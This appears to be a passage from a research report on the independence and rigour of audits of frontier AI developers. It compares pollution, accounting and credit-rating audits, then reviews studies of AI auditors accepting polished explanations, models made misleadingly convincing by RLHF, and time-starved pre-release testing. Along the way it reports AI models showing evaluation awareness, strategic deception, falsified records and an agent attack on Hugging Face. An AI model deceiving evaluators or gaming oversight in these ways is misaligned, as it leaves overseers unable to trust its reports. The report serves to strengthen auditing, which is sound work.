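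Eight points is a modest difference, but no fee or future contract depended on the answer, and the two groups' instructions differed by only one line. The auditors were probably also more careful than usual, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Their own valuations also favoured whoever had hired them, but that difference was not statistically significant.

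In the second experiment, members of the public played the buyer and seller of a company, or agents advising them. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's true value, and they earned extra money if they came close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had set. The sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

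Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client did well, and some hoped for further business from the client. The private estimates did not differ significantly between these groups. In a third experiment every agent received a fixed fee, and the same bias appeared. There was also no clear difference between agents who had chatted with their clients and those who had never met them.

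Money may still matter. The second experiment had only 56 agents spread over two sides and three pay schemes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agents had also begun as advocates, which makes them more like consultants who later become auditors than like auditors who never took a side. The most important finding for auditing is that the agents had a financial reason to be accurate and still could not correct a bias they partly knew about. Threatening auditors with punishment, as US law did after Enron, works poorly against errors that the auditor cannot see.

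Disclosure may not help much either. According to Decision Science News, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may give more biased advice, partly because they feel they have done their duty by admitting it. This is a reason to be cautious about public registers of auditors' financial ties, though readers still need to know about those ties to discount for them.

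### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies are a closer match to AI evaluators than pollution auditors are, because there were only a few of them and everyone in finance knew them. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate them. A package with the top rating, AAA, was supposed to be among the safest investments available. Scholl points to the agencies' risk of losing banks to a more lenient rival, and to penalties that arrived roughly a decade later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival.

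Bad ratings before a crash do not prove that payment caused them, since the agencies may have misjudged house prices like almost everyone else. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite give more direct evidence of the cause. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency, one that assigned ratings to bundles of debt and was closer to the business side, and one that monitored them. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

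Neither study used random assignment, so other differences between the teams or agencies could explain part of the gap. But the gap is in the same direction as the one found in Gujarat, and it appeared in a market where well-known raters had reputations to protect.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Evidence from AI audits is more limited. The best comes from New York City, which passed what *Null Compliance* (2024) describes as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and information about the audit is public. They must also notify candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023.

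In this narrow test, an auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups. If the tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), issued by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), requires an independent auditor to be capable of objective and impartial judgement. It excludes anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, anyone who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement that Gujarat abandoned in 2015.

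For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The study attributes the low numbers partly to the discretion that the law gives employers. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. A company whose recruiters can overrule the software may decide that it needs no audit. When an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law.

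In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and checked compliance. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the agency had found one. A comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

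Neither the students nor the comptroller repeated the bias tests, so their findings do not show that auditors paid by employers were lenient. They do show that a company can influence the public record without influencing the auditor, by deciding that no audit is necessary. The comptroller's figures also complicate the case against company payment, because they show that a reviewer with no conflict of interest can still do poor work. DCWP took no money from the employers it examined and still missed most of what a second team found.

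### How much carries over to AI laboratories

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on the evaluators of leading AI companies, and it would be difficult with so few companies. Only six signed the White House accord, whereas the Gujarat experiment included 473 plants. The experiment with accountants would be easier to copy. Researchers could give evaluators identical files of evidence about a model, tell half of them that the developer had hired them and the other half that an insurer had, and compare their conclusions.

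Until someone does this, the size of the Gujarat effect should not be applied to AI audits. The old pollution audits were cheap formalities that the regulator barely read, and an auditor could make up a reading without visiting the plant. METR and Apollo publish detailed reports for readers who look hard for mistakes, so fabricating results would be much riskier for them.

AI evaluation is more exposed in another respect, because its most important conclusions are judgements, such as whether a model would hide misbehaviour or whether a safeguard is adequate. These resemble the ambiguous accounting cases, where a single sentence about who had done the hiring was enough to change professionals' opinions. By contrast, a second team could measure a chimney a week or two later and compare its reading with the auditor's. A second team can also rerun a hacking test on the same model if the company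 has kept that version.

An evaluator with few clients depends more on each one. An evaluator with 20 equal clients risks 5% of its work by offending one, while an evaluator with four risks 25%. But credible evaluators are also scarce, which gives them some power. A company that dropped METR after a critical report would have few credible replacements, and journalists would ask why. This protection is strongest for the best-known evaluators and weak for a new firm that needs its first contract.

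Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in concentrated markets, and even in Gujarat they found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more. They add that US experience suggests reputation is not enough without regulators, even in very concentrated markets. In Scholl's examples, Arthur Andersen lost its customers after Enron, but the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of only $745,000. People have to discover a mistake before it can hurt an auditor's reputation. If an evaluator softens a paragraph about a weak safeguard and no disaster follows, readers will probably never know.

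New York's experience applies more directly, because an AI developer that decides which of its models need an audit has the same discretion as an employer deciding whether its software counts as a hiring tool. There are so few leading developers that outsiders would quickly notice a missing report on a public model, but they wouldn't notice one missing for a model that a company uses only internally.

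### Why refusing payment leaves a dependence on access

Some evaluators, including METR, refuse companies' money, which removes the most obvious incentive to favour them. Donor funding may also make it easier for an evaluator to think of the public as its client. This matters because auditors in the accounting experiment favoured whoever they believed had hired them.

Fees are only part of what an evaluator can lose by writing a harsh report. Its expected loss is roughly the added chance that the report ends the relationship, multiplied by the relationship's total value. Suppose that a harsh report raises that chance by 20 percentage points, and that the evaluator earns $3 million in fees and values continued access to unreleased models at $5 million. Its expected loss is then $1.6 million. If it refuses the fees, the expected loss falls to $1 million. These numbers are invented, but access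 is likely to be worth a lot to a research organisation, whose influence, recruitment and donations all depend on studying the newest systems.

Access is also harder to replace than money, because a foundation can make up for lost company payments, but no donor can buy an unreleased model elsewhere if OpenAI stops sharing it. This account fits METR's disclosures about its own incentives and its investigators' admission that the need for good relations affected some of their drafting decisions. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and this influence does not depend on who pays.

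Unpaid evaluation reproduces only a small part of the Gujarat reform. The money comes from outside the company, as it came from a central fund in Gujarat, but the company still decides whom to admit. Gujarat's plants could not dismiss an auditor who reported high pollution. The top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of auditor independence requires that someone other than the audited party appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access. An evaluator that refuses payment but needs an invitation meets only part of this standard. So does a government laboratory that tests models by voluntary agreement, even though it doesn't need the company's money.

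Even a temporary right to return would help with this. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. The three visits to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 showed that outsiders need that time at an AI company. Under a guaranteed three-year term, an evaluator could not lose its next visit over one critical report. Near the end of the term, though, the evaluator would again have a reason to please the company, unless someone else decided on the renewal.

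## Whether fluent outputs and explanations mislead auditors

An auditor with a guaranteed term and no money from the company would still have to interpret the evidence, and AI systems now write much of it. Suppose the auditor is examining a customer-service agent that issues refunds. The agent may report that it paid a refund when it credited the wrong account. When the auditor asks about the error, the company or the agent may give a polished explanation of why the error does not matter. The auditor's own analysis agent may then write a clear summary that cites the wrong records.

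The auditor can check the agent's output against the bank record, the company's explanation against its policy and logs, and the summary against the documents it cites.

### Outputs that look correct

The most detailed recent evidence on people comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

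Most of them had not simply skipped the checking. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check.)

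The largest drop came between general checking and checking a specific risk. In one task, the agent's code for totalling a member's charges ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. An auditor reading an AI system's output has the same problem, and one check that would give a different result if the output were wrong is more useful than ten that would not.

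The 39% is specific to these defects. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and the participants were volunteers with basic Python skills, not auditors. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Participants also did better just after the agent had visibly failed. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after such a failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases involved only six people. If the pattern is real, auditors may be least alert after a long run of good outputs, which is what they will usually see from a capable system.

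Dissanayake and colleagues did not compare polished code with clumsy code, so their results cannot show that fluency caused the misses. An older experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, comes closer to testing this. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model by rewarding answers people prefer. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. The training made the answers more convincing but did not make the model better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about reading passages and 18.3% on programming problems.

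Those models are long out of date, and an auditor should have more than ten minutes. But the result suggests a cause that could persist in newer models. If people reward answers they find convincing and can't spot every error, training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

Closer reading doesn't help with evaluation awareness, because a model that suspects it is being tested can still answer correctly, as GPT-5.5 did in Apollo's test. An auditor can compare test results with logs of ordinary use, or look for signs of deception in the model's internals, but both require more access than most evaluators get.

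### Explanations that follow a fault

After an auditor notices a problem, the company usually gets a chance to respond. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (May 2026) tested whether an AI auditor would drop a justified objection at this stage. It used 150 borderline cases about procurement, exceptions to access rules, and disclosures in model cards (documents that describe a model's performance and limits). In every case, an AI system called the "actor" had some acceptable evidence for a decision, but not enough to satisfy the policy.

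The actor submitted its decision and evidence, and the auditor recorded a private verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the actor then replied and the auditor gave a final verdict. A scorer checked whether the reply contained any new acceptable evidence and whether the evidence supported the final verdict.

In one case, the actor wanted to certify a model for release. The model's overall score was high enough, but it did worse on support for small businesses. The policy treated such a weakness as important unless the company had disclosed it or had an approved fix. The auditor objected at first. The actor then conceded that the record did not prove its strongest claim, but argued that certification with an explicit disclosure was reasonable and suggested leaving the weakness to follow-up testing.

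Replies like this, with no new evidence, changed a suspicious or negative verdict to "compliant" or "compliant with caveats" in 12% of cases. When the auditor was reminded to stay independent and not to accept confidence, urgency or a polished explanation in place of evidence, the rate was 4%, and false compliance from all causes fell from about 11% to about 5%. There was no false compliance in the 25 cases where the actor could not reply.

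Strange Loop Canon calls the problem "caveat laundering". The auditor mentions the missing evidence as a caveat to an approval when it should have been a reason to refuse one. The error is hard to spot because a report with caveats looks careful. With the reminder in place, the remaining failures all concerned model cards and occurred especially when the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and answer the exact point left open. A company that reviews a full draft report has the same advantage, but it needs to see much of the draft to correct factual errors.

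There was no false compliance in the 25 cases without a reply. If the true rate in that group had also been 12%, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.88²⁵, or about 4%, so it's fairly unlikely that replies had no effect. But the experiment can't show that banning replies works better than a reminder, because if the true rate had been 4%, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.96²⁵, or about 36%.

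The benefit of the reminder is uncertain too. The post doesn't name the models or give the number of cases behind the 12% and the 4%. If each figure came from 50 cases, for example, the comparison would be six failures against two, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 27% of the time even if the reminder did nothing. Compliance was also unsupported in every case, so an auditor that ignored all replies would have had a perfect score. The experiment could not measure how often such an auditor would wrongly reject a good explanation.

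A client's bare disagreement seems to affect AI auditors less than an explanation does. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), AI agents played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated, for example, how much a manufacturer should set aside for unpaid bills. Someone then told the agent that its estimate was too high or too low, without giving evidence or an argument. Management's figure was always lower than the audit team's, so "too high" pushed the agent in management's favour.

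When that push came from the client's chief financial officer, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials and the open-weight model Qwen3.8 in about a quarter. Hinting at a job with the client did not help the client either, and nearly all answers from the OpenAI and Anthropic models described the hint as a threat to the auditor's independence. A polite request to confirm or revise the estimate had almost no effect on 10 of the 12 model settings.

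Wang left out replies that contained arguments, because these would have added information that varied from case to case. The results of the two experiments are compatible if AI auditors resist a client's displeasure but sometimes accept its reasons. However, the experiments used different tasks and possibly different models. A better test would give the same auditor the same case twice, once with a bare objection and once with a well-written explanation that added no evidence.

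Human auditors are not clearly better at resisting clients. Wang reviews earlier experiments in which client pressure led auditors to propose smaller corrections to the accounts, although very heavy pressure led some to propose larger ones. Auditing standards address this by requiring auditors to corroborate management's explanation of an odd figure with other evidence.

A company can also mislead an auditor with a reassuring number. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested how AI models review work when they have false information about how often it contains errors. In each trial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked a brief containing nine figures from company accounts and could look up the original line for each figure.

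In this test, 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it always checked something and no errors got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed the wrong figure in nine briefs (22.5% of the total).

The reviewer had a sensible reason to skip the checks. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600 minutes. A full check would therefore have taken 27 minutes, while the expected loss from checking nothing was 18 minutes at a 3% error rate. The reviewer's arithmetic was correct, but the 3% rate was false, and at the true rate the expected loss was 180 minutes. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the error, so the false rate did harm by reducing how much it checked.

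Lijo also tried telling the reviewer to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing. Lijo tested only one model, with its costs written into the prompt, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other reviewers, let alone to people. But a company's statement that its monitoring is 97% accurate could similarly affect an audit by persuading the auditor that a large sample would be a waste of time. The auditor can avoid this by setting a minimum sample before hearing the company's figure. In another part of the experiment, a reviewer limited to one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, one with three lookups caught 48%, and one with nine caught them all.

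### Reports by the auditor's own analysis agents

Some audits involve so much material that the auditor must use analysis agents, and METR's investigators found that such agents can misread transcripts and adopt a wrongdoer's point of view. One common safeguard is to make the agent cite its evidence, but citations help only if they support the claims, and a reader can't tell whether they do by counting them.

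*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this with 60 passages from AI laws and policies. A small AI model wrote a report on each passage using an evidence package, a list of entries that each had a text, a source and a note on the entry's limits. The model could cite an entry only if it directly supported a finding. Some packages contained observations about the passage itself. Others contained white-box evidence, which here meant readable labels and other data from inside a second model as it processed the passage. In a control condition, Yoo secretly replaced the white-box evidence with evidence from a different passage.

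| Evidence package | Citations per report | Correctness (1–5) | Claims tied to the passage (1–5) | Misuse of evidence (1–5, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations about the passage | 3.9 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| White-box evidence | 10.1 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 2.50 |
| White-box evidence from the wrong passage | 9.7 | 3.63 | 2.67 | 5.00 |

The model cited the irrelevant evidence almost as often as the relevant evidence. In 39 of the 60 reports based on the wrong evidence, human reviewers gave scores of at least 4 out of 5 for both the correctness of the conclusions and the misuse of evidence. Only three of those 39 reports warned that their evidence was weak. One report was partly right about a passage of Chinese law on confidentiality and complaints, but cited evidence about transparency from another document.

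Irrelevant citations were partly harmless here because the model could read the passage and work out the correct answer without the package. They matter more in a company audit. Only the company's records can show whether a safety team approved a release, so a report that cites the wrong record may have no other basis for its conclusion.

Yoo got better results from a package that combined both kinds of evidence. Reports based on it were as correct as those based on observations about the passage, and reviewers found them slightly more useful, but the reports contained more misused evidence. The combined package was about seven times as long as the observations alone, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. The auditor model was small and old, and Yoo did not test whether a human auditor would have noticed the irrelevant citations.

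An auditor could still use the control condition before relying on an analysis agent, by giving the agent a file in which some records belong to another incident. If the agent confidently cites those records, the auditor knows that its citations need checking by hand. In the real audit, every important claim should point to a particular log entry or page, and a person should open the sources behind the main findings and a random sample of the rest.

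Analysis agents can also agree too readily with the auditor. In Wang's experiment, a bare objection from the partner in charge of the audit significantly changed the average estimate in nine of the 12 model settings. The GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 moved almost only towards the more cautious figure, while several other models moved in either direction. Agents that changed their estimate usually justified the change with a fresh calculation from the case file, and mentioned the partner in only a minority of cases.

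Anyone who reads the audit file later could wrongly conclude that the lead auditor and the agent reached the same figure independently, when the agent had followed the lead auditor. Wang therefore recommends logging the whole exchange, including every challenge, and not only the final explanation. The same problem could arise when one AI agent reviews another's work, since either may defer to the other and leave a record that looks like independent agreement.

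### When a verdict may change

Strange Loop Canon proposes a rule for the stage after the company replies. If the auditor first objected that the company had not shown it met a requirement, the verdict should change to compliant only if the company supplies acceptable evidence on that requirement, or if the auditor openly withdraws the requirement and explains why. The auditor has to write down the first verdict and the exact objection before the company responds, because otherwise nobody could tell later what had changed.

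The earlier example of a safety approval form dated two days after the release shows how the rule would apply. The auditor objects that nothing proves the safety team approved the release beforehand.

| Company's reply | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| The team approved it orally and filled in the form later | The objection stands, and the auditor asks for proof |
| Here are minutes of the approval, dated before the release | The verdict can change once the auditor has verified the minutes |
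| The policy allows written approval up to three days after release | The verdict can change if the policy in force at the time says so |
| The delay made no practical difference | The objection stands, but the report can discuss how serious it was |

One objection is that a good argument can justify a different verdict without new facts. For example, a company might point out that the auditor counted one failed test twice. The verdict should then change, even though the test results were already in the file. Strange Loop Canon accepts this objection and admits that its rule is very strict, partly because people must foresee what will count as evidence. It can also be hard to decide what is new when the company has reanalysed old facts.

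Judges face the same difficulty. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, write that a judge "must be persuadable, but not unduly so". They had 20 AI set-ups, using models from 2025, judge legal disputes on which real appeal judges had disagreed. Other AI models wrote the arguments for each side. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on which model was judging. The advocates were assigned sides at random, so the merits of the cases can't explain the stronger one's advantage.

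A stronger advocate may have found better legal points, so its wins don't prove that style outweighed substance. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate the arguments that lawyers had used in the real case, in all eight comparisons it won slightly more often than the same model without them, so content mattered to some extent.

A reasonable compromise is to let a company's argument change an audit verdict when someone else can check it without relying on how well the company presents it. For example, a second auditor who has not read the company's letter can recount the failed tests or look up the policy. That auditor cannot verify the claim that "follow-up testing can handle this weakness", because it is a promise about the future. The compromise works less well for vague requirements such as "adequate" or "material", where two honest auditors may disagree. In those cases, the report should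 include both the original objection and the reason for dropping it, so that readers can judge.

Recording the first verdict can make an AI auditor more likely to abandon it. In another test, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case without hearing any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11% of trials when it saw only the facts and the argument, and in 55% when the conversation also contained its first decision. All four Claude set-ups showed this pattern, while GPT-5.1 switched slightly less often when it could see its earlier decision. The researchers suspect that the Claude models were trying to please a user who seemed to disagree with them.

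An audit team can therefore keep the first verdict on file but ask a fresh agent to weigh the objection against the company's reply. Presenting both sides removes the impression that there is one user to please, but the order in which they appear can change the decision. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, between 11% and 58% of decisions changed, depending on the model. Running each case in both orders takes little extra compute, and a person can decide the cases where the answers differ.

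Asking an AI auditor to be more careful has had mixed results. The reminder in Strange Loop Canon's experiment may have helped, while Lijo's warning had almost no effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) also describes a limit to how much better instructions could improve an AI judge. The changes that worked took an option away from the judge, for example by fixing the order of the parts of its answer. The paper recommends letting fixed software checks make the final decision and treating the model's judgement as advice. In an audit, software could refuse to record a change from "unsupported" to "compliant" unless the file contained a new document or a written reason. The software couldn't check whether the document was relevant or the reason was sound, so a person would still have to read them.

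Wang suggests the softer measure of instructing the agent to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, not as a reason to revise. Wang hasn't tested this and warns against making agents immovable. When the case file contained three supporting documents as well as management's explanation, nearly all the models moved their estimates significantly towards management's figure, as they should. Any test of a strict rule should therefore include cases in which the company is right and count how often the auditor refuses to accept that.

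### Whether staff understand work that AI produced

The rules above assume that someone at the company knows the answer to the auditor's question. That is becoming less certain as AI systems write more of the code and run more of the experiments. An engineer who has not read the code may give the auditor an AI system's fluent explanation of it without being able to tell whether the explanation is true.

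Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to expose this. The auditor prepares without telling the team, then calls a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice, so staff have little time to cram. Staff can use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They have to explain why they chose a design, how the important parts of the code behave and what could make it fail. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody responsible for the work understands each important part. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does internally, since the whole field lacks that knowledge.

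The auditor then gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. The result depends on what staff understood when they approved the work, so they have to say if they learned an answer afterwards. Bodkin and colleagues also tell auditors to grade understanding rather than fluency or confidence, and to make allowances for anxiety and for people working in a second language. Otherwise, an oral examination could favour the same smooth talkers who mislead auditors in ordinary interviews.

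A company produces far too much work for auditors to examine all of it, so they have to sample. If staff would fail on a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, the chance would drop to 58%, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. The method is therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at finding the one badly understood safeguard that causes an accident. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing work that few people seem to have reviewed.

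Some evidence suggests that human review is becoming less thorough. Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from AI projects and found that, by mid-2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for code with signs of AI use and to 46% for other code. Fewer comments per line do not prove that people understand less, and because the rate fell in both groups, AI-written code can't be the whole explanation. Public projects may also differ from the private work of leading developers.

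Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company, and the grading rules are untested. Staff who passed one would show that they understand their system, but they could still describe its faults misleadingly, so auditors would have to compare their answers with the code and logs. Bodkin and colleagues propose a first trial without binding penalties, in which the company would only have to review and respond to the problems the auditors found.

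## What auditors miss when time is short

People who test AI models before release often have only days. When time is short, auditors tend to keep the standard tests, which they can run at once, and drop slower follow-up work that could have shown them something unexpected, such as opening the records behind a summary, repeating a test or questioning an engineer.

### What a short deadline removes

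The simplest effect of a short deadline is that auditors run fewer tests. If an evaluator runs 300 trials and never sees a model sabotage its task, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate in trials of that kind is below about 1%. After only 30 clean trials, the evaluator can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10%. This difference matters a great deal for a model that customers will use millions of times a day.

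Short deadlines also weaken elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do. Models often do better with a good scaffold, the software that gives them tools, memory and repeated attempts, but building one takes time. In one test in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster. It achieved a 190-fold speedup at best with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup takes a person about eight hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40. An evaluator with time for only the standard scaffold would therefore have placed the model just below the eight-hour level, even though it could already exceed the 40-hour level.

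According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses with basic prompting, but they usually can't design new tests, build custom scaffolds or rerun tests that failed.

Companies often give evaluators an unfinished version of the model so that testing can start sooner. *A Science of Scheming* lists Apollo Research's past assessments, including those of an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and near-final versions of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in early 2026. Apollo found more strategic deception in the Opus 4 snapshot than in any other leading model it had studied. Further training can reduce or increase such behaviour, so a finding about a snapshot needs at least a short repeat test on the version customers will get.

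Auditors also check surprising results less when time is short. On the evening of 9 July, two days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, seven of them stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. Some agents had been trying a risky experiment on themselves, and Wijk and colleagues suspected that this was why the seven stopped, but they had no chance to confirm it. Their records also suffered, and they write that they no longer recall some of the searches they ran on their first visit.

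Finally, the findings may arrive after the decision they were meant to inform. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and said it would publish a report on the model's sabotage risk shortly afterwards. METR (2026) reviewed that report in March, which was too late to influence the release, though the review could still influence later safeguards. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined another Anthropic report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Neither document covered Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

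### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on human review of AI output, gives a simple condition for whether reviewers have enough time:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L is larger than C, reviewers have to skip some items or check each one less carefully, so they catch fewer errors. Naito presents this as a hypothesis about institutions and has not fitted it to data. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but L depends on how thorough a review the reader wants.

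For example, assume that the three people who investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026 worked ten hours a day for six days and only read transcripts.

| Material | Reviewer time | Time for each transcript |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,300 or so transcripts | 3 people × 10 hours × 6 days = 180 hours | About 8 minutes |
| The 1,196 supplied for the last two days | 3 people × 10 hours × 2 days = 60 hours | About 3 minutes |

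The investigators had less time than this in reality, because they also interviewed researchers, built software and wrote their report.

If each transcript had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, which is far less than many had, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours. Reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours. The investigators had 180 hours, enough to read less than 0.3% of the material. Even if an AI tool had cut the reading by 95%, the remaining 3,250 hours would have been 18 times what they had.

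The auditors could have read a random sample instead. At two hours per transcript, enough to check the main passages, 180 hours would cover 90 transcripts. That sample would almost certainly have included at least one of the 96 or more transcripts with falsified records. But if only four agents in the whole set had thought about warning a human, the chance of including any of those four would have been about 25%. Auditors who are short of time can still find common problems by sampling, but they will probably miss rare ones, and a single rare event may matter most.

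Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the work keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. The paper is about places such as patent offices and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work. An AI company doesn't take open submissions, but its agents can produce records much faster than an audit team can grow, so its auditors could face the same problem.

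### Patent examiners and accountants

Patent offices provide some of the best evidence that less time leads to worse reviews. When examiners are promoted, their employer expects them to spend fewer hours on each application. Research that Naito cites found that promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. Because these examiners also had more experience, the decline is hard to blame on lack of skill. But a promotion can change other things about a job, and patent examiners review documents, not software.

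Time pressure made the examiners more lenient. Carelessness alone might also have led them to wrongly refuse more applications. One likely reason for the leniency is that a refusal needs a written argument that the applicant can challenge, while a grant needs much less. Similarly, an AI auditor who finds a safeguard inadequate has to defend that finding to the company and perhaps its lawyers, whereas "we found no evidence of a problem" takes little time to defend. Deadlines may therefore favour the audited company even when nobody there intends it.

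Financial auditors have long worked to a fixed budget of hours for each task. One known danger is premature sign-off, in which an auditor running out of hours marks a step as complete without finishing it. Someone who reads the file later can't tell from the signature whether the auditor finished the work.

Lijo's AI reviewer caught fewer planted errors when it could look up fewer lines, though people might choose what to check better or worse than the model did. Low fees similarly limited checking in Gujarat's old pollution audits, but the plants also chose their auditors, so low fees alone don't explain the false readings.

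### Testing periods for AI models since 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Financial Times story drew on eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers (TechBriefly, 2025, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns*). OpenAI defended its balance between speed and thoroughness and said it tested versions close to the final ones.

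These three articles repeat one newspaper's story, so they don't confirm one another. The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the loss, because testers can now reuse tools they had to invent in 2023, although those tools help least with whatever is new about a model.

Companies' own figures are more reliable but less detailed. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked developers for the longest continuous period that any outside evaluator had to test a model before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, chose "more than three weeks". OpenAI, answering about its o3 model, chose "more than two weeks", which on the survey's scale means no more than three. xAI had not commissioned any outside testing. OpenAI's longest period was therefore shorter than the 20 business days, or four weeks, that the AI Evaluator Forum later described as often necessary, and its other evaluators may have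 had less time. OpenAI also limited how many requests evaluators could send, which reduced how much testing they could do in the time they had.

Evidence from 2026 does not suggest that outside testers now routinely get much longer. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that pre-release access rarely starts more than a few weeks before the release. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.6 for three working days, and its US counterpart tested it for one week. SecureBio got four days to test Astra in the autumn.

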